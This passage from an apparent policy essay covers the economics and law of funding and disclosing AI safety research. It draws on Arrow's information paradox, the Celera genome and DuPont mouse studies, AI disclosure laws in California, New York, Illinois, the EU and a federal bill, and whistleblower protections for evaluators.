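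With so few companies, an agreement may well be possible, and they could negotiate it through bodies like the Frontier Model Forum. But even if the developers cooperated perfectly, they would not count the 20 that goes to the public. If the finding cost 18, the four would not fund it, because it is worth only 16 to them.

Exclusivity is another way to fund the work. Suppose the finding would be worth 12 to one developer if it could keep the finding secret and use it to attract its rivals' customers. That developer would pay the 10 and the research would get done, but the other three developers and their users would go without the finding. Part of the 12 would also be business taken from rivals, which is no gain to society.

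A public funder may also have to offer more than the contractor's costs. A contractor that could sell the finding exclusively for up to 12 may turn down a grant that covers only its costs of 10 and requires publication, so the funder might have to offer 13. That would still be good value, since the public would get benefits of 20 and the developers 16, but a funder that considers only costs would lose the finding to the developer.

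Arrow (1962) set out the general problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Information often costs very little to pass on, so once it exists, everyone who can benefit should have it for no more than that cost. At that price, nobody has a commercial reason to produce it. Property rights can provide one, but to the extent that they do, some people who would have benefited go without.

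Research is also risky, and its results are hard to own. Suppose, in Arrow's example, that tests show a metal resists heat. Someone who then tests chemically related metals is using that discovery and in principle should pay for it, as should anyone who benefits from the second researcher's findings. No patent system could track all these payments. For these reasons, Arrow expected a free-enterprise economy to invest too little in research, especially basic research, whose results mainly feed into other research. A firm is likely to profit from basic research only if it can stop others from using the results.

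The same reasoning applies well to an explanation of why models deceive their users. Such an explanation may eventually lead to several products, but the group that finds it probably won't sell them.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Richard Nelson (2006) stood by the view in his 1959 paper that universities and public laboratories are usually better places for basic research than company laboratories, because they are much more used to making their findings fully public.

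In 1959 Nelson had partly accepted that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses, but by 2006 he thought that most modern research, including most university research, belonged to fields defined by practical problems, such as the study of cancer. Alignment research is also largely defined by a practical problem. Ownership therefore matters more than the 1959 paper suggested, because companies have more reason to seek control of basic findings that are also useful. Nelson had also assumed that nobody could patent basic findings, and later admitted that he had been wrong.

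### Selling something the buyer cannot inspect

An evaluator may struggle to sell a finding even when one developer would gladly pay for it. Arrow pointed out that a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing. A developer told only that its safeguards have a serious weakness can't tell whether the attack is new or one its engineers fixed last month, but once the evaluator describes the attack, the developer no longer needs to buy it.

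A confidentiality agreement doesn't completely solve this. The developer could promise to pay if the attack turned out to be new, but the developer itself would then decide whether it was. It may also refuse to sign because it fears that the evaluator will later claim credit for something the developer's own staff had discovered.

Arrow suggested that buyers might pay for information according to what similar information had been worth in the past. That would push the best findings out of the market. If nine out of ten reported weaknesses are worth 2 to the developer and the tenth is worth 42, the average is 6. A developer that can't tell them apart will pay at most 6 for any of them, so nobody would spend 10 looking for a weakness worth 42.

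Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, replies that a buyer can often know beforehand whether information is relevant. The buyer is then unsure whether the seller can obtain the information and will disclose it reliably. This describes the market for evaluations fairly well. A developer knows that it wants to hear about weaknesses against cyberattacks, but it has to judge whether a particular team can find them and will describe them honestly. Arrow had similarly compared research contracts to professional services, where the client pays for the seller's best judgement rather than a specific result.

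This helps explain why developers usually hire evaluators for a period of work instead of buying finished findings. But it also means that they settle the terms before anyone knows what the work will produce, with the consequences for ownership described earlier. It also favours well-known evaluators, since a newcomer can't prove its ability without giving away its best work.

Arrow's problem is even worse for the public, because someone deciding whether to use a model may not know there is a warning to ask for, even one they might value highly.

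### Who has a reason to improve a product

Monitoring products avoid much of this difficulty because a customer can try one without learning how it works. But Arrow also showed that a dominant company gains less from an improvement than an outside inventor who can license it to competing firms.

Suppose it costs 6 to monitor one customer's AI agents, and 10 − *p* customers would buy the service at a price of *p*. An invention would reduce the cost per customer to 2.

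- If competing firms sell monitoring at cost, the price starts at 6 and there are 4 customers. The inventor can charge the firms a royalty of 4 per customer, which leaves the price at 6 and earns the inventor 16.
- If one company controls the market and only it can invent, it starts by charging 8 to 2 customers, for a profit of 4. With the invention it would charge 6 to 4 customers and earn 16. Its gain is only 12, because it already had the 4.
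- If competing firms could use the invention free of charge, the price would fall to 2, there would be 8 customers, and those customers would gain 24 in total.

If the research cost 14, the outside inventor would do it but the dominant company would not. If it cost 20, neither would do it, even though free use would be worth 24. Under the royalty, four customers still go without monitoring even though they would pay more than it costs to serve them.

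Arrow conceded that a dominant company may find it easier to keep others from copying an invention, which gives it more reason to invent. Still, the example suggests that a developer with the leading monitoring system has less reason to replace it than its technical advantages would imply. A funder that wants better monitoring should probably not give all its money to the current leader.

Garber and Romer's *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research* identifies direct subsidies and stronger property rights as the two basic tools for governments that want more research. Subsidies can pay for open findings, whereas property rights raise money by letting the owner restrict use of the findings. The harm from this restriction depends on how much follow-on research it prevents, which two studies in biology have measured.

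### Genes that Celera sequenced first

Two groups raced to sequence the human genome around the turn of the century. The public Human Genome Project put its data in the public domain. Celera, a private company, released a draft in 2001 but restricted how others could use it. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared what later happened to the genes from each group.

Celera's restrictions were fairly mild. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it for noncommercial research and publish their results. Nobody could redistribute it, and a company that wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it again, which everyone expected to happen by 2003.

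Celera held 1,682 of 27,882 genes in this way for up to two years. By 2009, those genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications on their links to traits and diseases, compared with 2.1 for the other genes first sequenced in 2001. Diagnostic tests used 3.0% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

This comparison may be unfair to Celera. The public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with. When Williams accounted for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the gap shrank but didn't disappear. Williams also followed the same genes over time. While Celera's restrictions applied, a gene received 0.11 fewer publications a year, a reduction equal to about 45% of the average, and was 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a known link to a trait.

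The most convincing test used only Celera's genes. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications on a gene did not predict when it was resequenced. The two groups soon had similar numbers of publications each year, but knowledge about the later group stayed behind. The results were consistent with an extra year of restrictions causing the permanent loss of a year's research.

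Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. The world may still have been better off with Celera. The public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered the race, and getting data on every gene earlier may have been worth more than the research lost on some of them.

The study gives reason to worry about temporary secrecy in safety research. One of OpenAI's published contract passages allows some findings to be released after two years, about the longest that Celera held any gene. Competitors and academics could see Celera's data throughout, whereas a confidential safety finding may be unknown to the people who could build on it. This suggests that the loss from secrecy could be larger in AI, but that is uncertain. Another team may discover the same weakness independently within weeks, and a weakness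 in one discarded model may be of little use to researchers by the time it is disclosed.

The study also separates research from commercial use. Celera let academics use its data for free and charged companies, but academic publications and tests were both still fewer. A contract that permits noncommercial research may therefore still harm research. Scientists may avoid a topic if they expect trouble when someone tries to apply their results.

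### Access to engineered mice

The second study concerns research tools. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two techniques for engineering laboratory mice. Academics needed costly licences, had to report to DuPont every year, and faced possible claims on whatever they discovered with the mice. In 1998 and 1999, DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that removed most of these obstacles. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

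In an early draft of *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) examined 2,171 types of mouse, each described in its own scientific article. The agreements covered 130 of them, and the rest came from other techniques whose terms did not change. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite the article that introduced it, so citations show roughly how much research each mouse supports. Murray and colleagues compared citations before and after the agreements, and used the other mice to estimate how citations would have changed without the agreements.

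| Change after the agreements | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| All citations | 30% |
| All citations, first three years after an adjustment period | 22% |
| All citations, later years | 43% |
| Citations by senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | 38% |
| Citations by senior authors who had | 13% (not statistically significant) |

The increase came mostly from newcomers, who took the research in new directions. The citing articles included more keywords that had never appeared in connection with the same mouse. The published version, by Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016), also found more newcomers and more varied research. It found no drop in the number of new engineered mice, although easier access could in theory have discouraged people from making them.

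Citations are an imperfect measure. Only 28 of the mice used the Cre-lox technique, so the estimates for that group depend on relatively few articles. The study also can't show whether DuPont would have invested in the techniques without the prospect of patents, because it already had the patents before the agreements.

The results apply most directly to safety tools, such as test code, monitoring software or models deliberately trained to misbehave. If a developer shares these only with established partners, it will mainly get more of the research those partners already do. Someone with an unexpected idea may work at a university that has never dealt with the company, and may be unable to justify months of negotiation for an experiment that will probably fail.

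Openness in this case also meant supplying the mice, which a nonprofit laboratory kept and distributed. Scientists had always been able to read the original articles, but that was not enough. Similarly, a paper that describes a dangerous behaviour may lead to little further work if the developer has withdrawn the model version that showed it.

### What funding terms have to settle

Nelson argued in 2006 that deciding how much of science should be public requires asking who funds it, who does it and on what terms. The genome and mouse cases provide four sets of terms to compare with OpenAI's published passage for researchers.

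| Arrangement | Research use | Sharing the results | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Open to all | Laboratories had to post data within 24 hours | Open to all |
| Celera, 2001–2003 | Free for noncommercial academic work | Academics could publish, but not redistribute the data | Needed a negotiated licence |
| DuPont's mice before the NIH agreements | Costly licence and annual reports | – | Possible claims on later discoveries |
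| DuPont's mice after the agreements | Form and small fee for academics | – | No claims on later discoveries from academic work |
| OpenAI's passage for researchers | – | No approval needed for released versions; otherwise approval or a wait | Outside the publication exception |

Funders of alignment research face the same choices. Governments fund it through programmes such as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research agency. Philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving also support it, and developers offer grants and fellowships. A single standard intellectual property clause would suit few of the four outputs in the earlier example.

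An alignment method does the most good if developers can build it into their products. An open licence that allows commercial use is therefore a better grant condition than a noncommercial licence, which would exclude the companies that need to use the method. The open licence leaves the grantee with less to sell, so the grant has to cover the full cost of the research.

The funder of a private test set should want the questions kept secret, but several evaluators should be able to run them on any company's models. Who holds the questions also matters, because a developer that pays for a test of its own and its rivals' models can end up owning most of it, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

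A funder could reasonably let a grantee sell a monitoring product if the grantee published how often the product failed as well as how often it worked. Ownership hardly matters for a warning, but the grantee needs a clear right to share the warning with the public and a government body after a fixed period for repairs.

Leaving ownership with the researchers does not guarantee that results will be open. According to Murray and colleagues, American universities were receiving more than 3,000 patents a year by the 2000s and held over 40,000. The University of Utah had a patent on the most common technique for engineering mice, and scientists could use it freely only because the university did not enforce the patent. A grant agreement that gives a university ownership of the results therefore lets the university decide how open they will be.

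Developer-funded grants need particular care because the funder may also supply the model. A fellow may then need the same company's permission both to use an unreleased version and to publish. Having the developer give the money to an independent body that sets the publication terms would help, but the developer would still control access to the model.

### What grantees may still hold back

Public funding removes one reason for researchers to withhold findings, since a government rarely loses sales when a model turns out to be unsafe. But researchers paid by the public or a foundation still have several other reasons not to report everything.

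Null results are probably the findings most often left unpublished. A team might spend six months on a method for detecting deception and find that it doesn't work. Writing this up would take another month, and the paper would do less for their careers than a month on something new. If the team skips it and three other teams each spend 10 months on the same method, the first team has saved a month or two and the others have lost 30 in total. The write-up is itself a public good, and the original grant may not have paid for it. The funder can fix this at little cost by holding back, say, a tenth of the grant until the team publishes a report, and paying it whether or not the method worked.

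Researchers also delay good results, often because they want to be first with the next one. The genome project shows that public money alone does not prevent this. Before 1996, American policy gave publicly funded laboratories six months to release their sequences. That year, the heads of the largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post the data within 24 hours. The funder expected to rate later applications lower if they came from laboratories that didn't comply.

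Requiring publication within 24 hours would be reckless for a newly discovered attack, and most alignment results need far more interpretation than a gene sequence. But a six-month delay can last most of a model's useful life. A grant could instead require the team to register its question at the start, promptly tell the affected developer about any serious weakness, and publish within a fixed number of months. Registering the question would also protect the team's claim to have had the idea first.

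Some hazardous details should stay private no matter who funds the research, and the Canadian reporting standard allows for this. But researchers can also call a finding "too dangerous to publish" to hide weak evidence or to keep a lead over other teams. A funder could ask a second researcher to check that the withheld material exists and supports the conclusion. A government funder may also have its own reasons for secrecy, for example if its intelligence agencies want to use an attack the research describes.

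Criticism is the most awkward case, because a grantee that depends on one foundation may hesitate to publish evidence that the foundation's favourite research programme has failed. Researchers who depend on government grants may also hesitate to criticise the government's own safety tests. Charitable or public funding makes little difference if the people whose work is criticised also decide on the next grant.

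The developer also keeps control of access when someone else funds the research. Before the NIH agreements, publicly funded scientists who wanted to use DuPont's mice still had to accept DuPont's terms. The NIH helped by negotiating one set of terms for everyone. Funders of alignment research could try to negotiate standard access and publication rights with developers for all their grantees. An individual university has little to bargain with, but a developer might find it embarrassing to refuse several governments and foundations at once.

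Some evidence suggests that universities are nonetheless more open than companies. Williams cites work by Moon on genetics, which found that after a link between a gene and a trait became known, research organisations outside academia became less likely to publish than universities. That is a good reason to fund university work, but it doesn't show that universities report everything they find. Complete reporting requires conditions that apply after the grant is awarded and someone at the funder to check that they are met.

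### Prizes and payment after the fact

A funder could pay for results instead of choosing research in advance. This deals with Arrow's information problem, since the funder sees the finding before deciding what it is worth. If payment requires publication, this approach also separates the researcher's reward from any charge to users, as Arrow thought an ideal system would.

The main drawback of prizes is the risk to the teams that compete for them. Say a team must spend 10 to attempt an alignment method and has a one in four chance of success. A prize of 40 would only just cover its cost on average, and a small nonprofit that can't afford a three in four chance of losing 10 still won't enter. If four teams try independently, there is a 68% chance that at least one succeeds, but only one can win the prize. Each team's chance of winning falls to about 17%, so the prize would have to be about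 58 for a team to break even on average.

Several attempts can be valuable in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work. Arrow recommended a wide variety of studies at that stage. But he also thought that researchers should use all available information to choose each next step, and rivals for a prize have a strong incentive to hide what they have learned. The prize may produce an open result only after two years of secrecy.

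Charles Hitch, in a comment printed with Arrow's paper, describes how the American military moved away from this kind of competition. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes with their own money, and the Army Air Corps flew them against each other. The winner received a production contract and the losers got nothing. By the early 1960s a new aircraft or missile could cost $500 million to $2 billion to develop, so the Air Force chose between designs on paper and paid the winner's costs. Companies then made optimistic promises, and the Air Force tended to pick the most optimistic. Hitch thought the newer policy was seriously inefficient and that part of the answer might be to share the risk.

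Funders of safety research can likewise pay for promised work or for demonstrated results. A prize would suit a problem with a clear test and moderate costs, such as building a monitoring tool that must catch a hidden set of attacks. It would suit embedded evaluation badly, because the best outcome may be a careful report that found nothing alarming, and nobody could have written the winning condition beforehand.

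Retrospective funding is more flexible because the funder doesn't have to define success in advance. It can reward the work from, say, the past three years that proved most useful. But the researchers have already spent the money, and once they have published, the funder can benefit without paying. A team that sees an even chance of receiving 20 for work that cost 10 can expect only to break even, after waiting years. A promise to pay is more believable if the funder sets the money aside at the start and lets independent judges award it.

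The judges will also tend to reward work whose value they can see, such as a new technique that many papers cite. If a warning led a company to delay a release and nothing bad happened, they will find it much harder to tell whether the warning prevented an accident or caused a pointless delay. They may never learn about the most useful private warnings.

A funder can also buy a finding that someone already owns and release it. Williams suggests that the public sector could have paid Celera a fee to put its genes in the public domain, an idea based on economist Michael Kremer's proposal for patent buyouts. In the earlier example, exclusive use was worth 12 to one developer and shared use 4, so that developer should accept anything above 8 to release the finding. The other three developers would gain a total of 12, not counting any benefit to the public.

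Buyouts work less well for findings that reflect badly on the developer. A developer that expects to lose 30 in sales from a warning would want at least 30 to release it, and it would be strange for the public to pay a company to admit that its safeguards had failed. Regular buyouts could also encourage developers to acquire exclusive rights just to sell them back. The funder also has to estimate the value of a finding it may not have seen, which is Arrow's problem again.

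The most practical way to apply these ideas may be to make only part of the payment depend on success. Arrow suggested this for research contracts, with the rest of the money covering costs. For safety research, a funder could pay the costs in advance, pay a fixed amount when the full report is published, and keep a smaller sum for retrospective awards. The fixed amount should be the same whether the findings are good, bad or null, and large enough that researchers don't gain by moving to the next project without publishing.

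## Legal duties to disclose and protection for those who do

Funders can attach conditions only to their own money, so a developer that pays for its own testing can avoid them. A statute can require that developer to report findings it would rather keep private, and can protect people who report them without its permission.

In the running example, the evaluator has told the developer that its safeguards fail against a kind of cyberattack, and the release date has not changed. The law could impose three duties. A duty to tell the client would get the finding to engineers who can repair the fault. A duty to tell an authority would get it to someone who may be able to delay the release and who can safely hold the attack details. A duty to tell the public would let customers decide for themselves, usually with less detail.

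Evaluators normally owe the first duty under their contracts. The other two come mostly from statutes, which nearly always place the duty on the developer. If its client reports nothing, an evaluator may therefore break no law by staying silent, and its contract may forbid it to report the findings itself.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries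 of the risks from models they use internally. Every covered developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the type of redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

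The cyberattack weakness would probably not count as a critical safety incident, because the definition covers things like stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), actual harm and loss of control. The developer would have to mention the weakness only if it belonged in the summary of a catastrophic risk assessment, and even then a vague sentence might be enough. But SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could not claim that the model had refused every request. A summary that praised the safeguards without mentioning the failure might also be unlawful.

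New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish a safety framework and report to the state, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three laws that requires audits. In June, the firm expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign it soon, and Charnock and colleagues later listed it among existing regulatory requirements. Large developers must hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's section on frontier developers. They must also publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

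An early version of California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, which could then use the certificate as a defence in some injury lawsuits. An early version of AB 1405, another Californian bill, would have required auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits and let members of the public report auditors' misconduct. Both bills changed in the legislature, and neither is among the three state laws that DLA Piper compared.

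### The EU code and the Commission's own tests

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risk. A signatory can skip this step in two cases: if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory looks early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and cannot appoint any. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

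Signatories then send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, which should include any available reports by the outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A strict contract could therefore keep an evaluator's report out of the developer's submission, although the AI Office can ask the developer for more information. The code also says that evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, which is hard to reconcile with a contract that gives the developer a veto.

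The public gets less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

The Commission can also evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so. Its draft rules of March 2026 would give it access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's own employees can use. It could also order the developer to switch off logs that might reveal what the evaluators were testing. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed out that the draft did not require the Commission to publish what it found. The Commission could therefore learn a great deal from an evaluation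 without the public learning anything.

The institute recommended publishing summaries. It also wanted the Commission to keep complainants' names confidential by default, because a company that builds its product on someone else's model could lose access to that model, or have to pay more for it, after complaining. The draft included detailed protections for business secrets but did not explicitly protect complainants' identities.

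### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. The original text would create two kinds of outside review.

Large developers, meaning those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own published frameworks. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

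Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and to an Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the developer could not edit or delay the government's copy. The lead assessor would have to certify that the report omitted no material information, and the report would have to describe any material limits on access. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to stop using the model.

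These clauses are unusual because they require the evaluator itself to tell an authority. An unlicensed evaluator that tested the model before release would not have that duty.

The public version of a verifier's report could omit trade secrets, private information, and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer could also withhold its "risk-prevention mechanisms", and might argue that these include the success rate of attacks on its safeguards. Redactions would have to be no wider than reasonably necessary, and the public version would have to describe and justify them. Federal and state law officers could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, but the bill doesn't give verifiers the same right. The government's copy would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

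The licensing rules give verifiers a useful incentive to report problems. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, but not if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An honest adverse report would protect the verifier's business, whereas in the earlier contract example such a report cost the evaluator $300,000.

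The bill is a long way from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original version would have prevented states from adding significant requirements on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws, but she had not released the text by the end of the month.

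Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, the subject of METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic. The current Congress ends in early January, so the bill will probably have to start again in the next one. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that a Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate at a December panel all doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year.

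The White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates no legal duty. President Trump called it "morally binding", but The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* describes it as a voluntary pledge by executives from Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator negotiating with a developer could cite the accord's promise of independent evaluation, but could not sue if the developer refused to allow it.

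### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A law that requires developers to publish what they know may lead some of them to find out less. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2012) analysed this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*.

1. Testing a product for risks costs money, and nobody forces the firm to do it.
2. Customers pay more for a product they know to be safe and less for one they know to be risky.
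3. Customers can't tell whether a firm that stays silent has tested its product.
4. A duty to disclose applies only to information the firm has.
5. A firm under this duty must therefore publish a bad result and bear the full loss, while a firm without the duty can hide the result among the silences of firms that never tested.
6. Testing is therefore more profitable for firms that may stay silent, and more of them will do it.

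An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of all models have a serious weakness. A developer earns 100 if customers know its model is sound, 40 if they know it is weak, and 70 if they know only that it is untested. Testing costs 10 for half of the developers and 40 for the other half.

Under a duty to disclose, a developer that tests earns 70 on average, because good and bad results are equally likely. Paying for the cheaper test reduces that to 60. A developer that doesn't test earns 70, so no developer tests.

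Without the duty, developers with cheap tests will test, publish good results and hide bad ones. Half of all developers are then silent because they never tested, and their models are worth 70 on average. Another quarter are silent because they are hiding a weakness, and their models are worth 40. Customers therefore value a silent developer's model at 60. A developer with a cheap test can expect (100 + 60)/2 − 10 = 70 from testing, more than the 60 it would get by not testing. One with an expensive test can expect only 40 from testing, so it doesn't test.

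| Rule | Share of developers that test | What customers learn |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | Half | A quarter of models are sound; nothing certain about the rest |
| Duty to disclose known results | None | Nothing |
| Duty to test and to disclose | All | Every result |

The duty to disclose gives the worst result here, even though everyone obeys it. The comparison would change if developers already had good reasons to test. One such reason is that a developer must find weaknesses to repair them, and any developer that tests for this reason will have results to publish. Customers benefit from a rule that makes firms share information they already have, so Polinsky and Shavell do not claim that voluntary disclosure is always better. The choice depends on whether that benefit outweighs the lost testing.

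They find the same conflict when firms are liable for harm only if they were negligent. If a firm must pay for all the harm its product causes, negligent or not, its customers will be compensated, so they have no reason to pay less for a risky product. The firm then has no reason to hide a bad result, and the two disclosure rules work equally well. This kind of liability is unlikely to solve the problem for frontier AI, because a developer may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe and victims may struggle to prove which model caused the harm.

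The natural remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. In the example, a developer that must test can no longer gain by staying ignorant, so customers learn every result. The tests cost an average of 25 per developer, so the rule is worthwhile if customers and the public gain more than that from the information.

Unless the law defines the test well, a developer can meet a duty to test and still learn little that it would have to disclose. If it expects to dislike the result, it can offer the evaluator four days of access, a heavily filtered version of the model or a narrow question. Keith reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association made a related point at the December panel, saying that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. The point is sound, although an industry group has obvious reasons to want delay.

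### Which laws require both

SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose clear duties to disclose and at most an indirect duty to test. Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it assesses catastrophic risks and then follow its own description. If it describes demanding tests, it has to run them, but it can also promise less. Neither law requires a developer to let outsiders test its model.

Illinois requires both disclosure and an outside audit, but the audit concerns compliance. An auditor could confirm that a developer had run every test in its framework without running the tests itself or assessing whether they were any good. In the running example, the auditor might correctly report that the developer had followed its procedures even though the cyberattack weakness remained. A compliance audit could also encourage developers to write frameworks that are easy to satisfy.

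The EU code comes closest among the rules that already apply, since signatories should have outsiders test their models and should report to the AI Office. Its weaknesses are the two exceptions and the limited duty to inform the public. The FRONTIER Act would impose both duties on the largest developers and have a licensed verifier judge the quality of the developers' own tests.

| Rules | Duty to disclose | Duty to admit outsiders | Status in December 2026 |
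|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | To the state and the public | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | To the state and the public | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework, among other duties | Annual compliance audit | Passed by the legislature |
| EU code, Appendix 3.5 | Mainly to the AI Office | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions | In use, for developers that signed |
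| FRONTIER Act, July text | To the government and the public | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Under revision |
| White House Accord | None in law | Promised but not defined | Voluntary |

### What a confidentiality agreement cannot forbid

An evaluator's staff may still have a legal right to report a finding if the developer doesn't report it. The right usually belongs to individuals and covers only reports to certain recipients about certain subjects.

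The broadest American protection for people who disclose trade secrets is in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A person is immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court document filed under seal.

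The immunity covers any individual, including an evaluator's staff. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements with their employees, which under the Act include individual contractors and consultants for this purpose. An employer that leaves out the notice can still sue the worker, but it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from them under the Act.

The third condition is the hardest for the staff in the running example to meet. Weak safeguards may not violate any law. But if the developer publishes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, it may violate SB 53, which gives the staff a suspected violation to report. Disclosure laws can therefore widen the protection for whistleblowers without mentioning them. The immunity would still not cover a report to a journalist, another evaluator or the UK's AI Security Institute. Its wording also refers to trade secret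 law, so a developer might try to sue for breach of contract instead.

A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from telling the Commission's staff about a possible securities violation. The rule could help if a developer misled investors about a serious safety problem, but it would not help if the developer had described the problem honestly.

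#### Employees and contractors

Whistleblower laws often give contractors weaker protection from retaliation than employees. SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. The protection covers only employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes an outside evaluator's staff, who do not work for the developer.

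New York's general whistleblower law covers individual contractors who are not themselves employers. A freelance chemist who tested a model's safeguards might qualify, but METR would not, because it is an organisation with its own staff. DLA Piper reports that the June draft of the federal Great American AI Act protected independent contractors as well as employees who reported violations of federal AI law. The draft would not have protected someone who reported a danger that no federal law prohibited.

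European law offers broader protection. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who work under the direction of a company's contractors and suppliers, and an agreement cannot take these rights away. The directive covers breaches of the AI Act. It also protects some public disclosures, for instance if the authorities fail to act on an earlier report or if the breach poses an imminent danger to the public interest.

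Most of these laws were written with dismissal in mind, but a developer can punish an evaluator less visibly by declining to renew a contract, reducing the evaluator's access or choosing someone else for the next model. The evaluator would find it very hard to prove that this was retaliation. Escalation terms in embedded agreements may help more, because the developer has agreed in advance whom the evaluator may tell.

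### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how unclear the limits can be even for employees. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI started looking for a leak after a September article about the design of its Astra model. The company suspected three safety researchers of giving information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear. OpenAI dismissed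 all three about a week later, on 1 October.

OpenAI said its investigation found violations of "clear policies" on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave few other details publicly.

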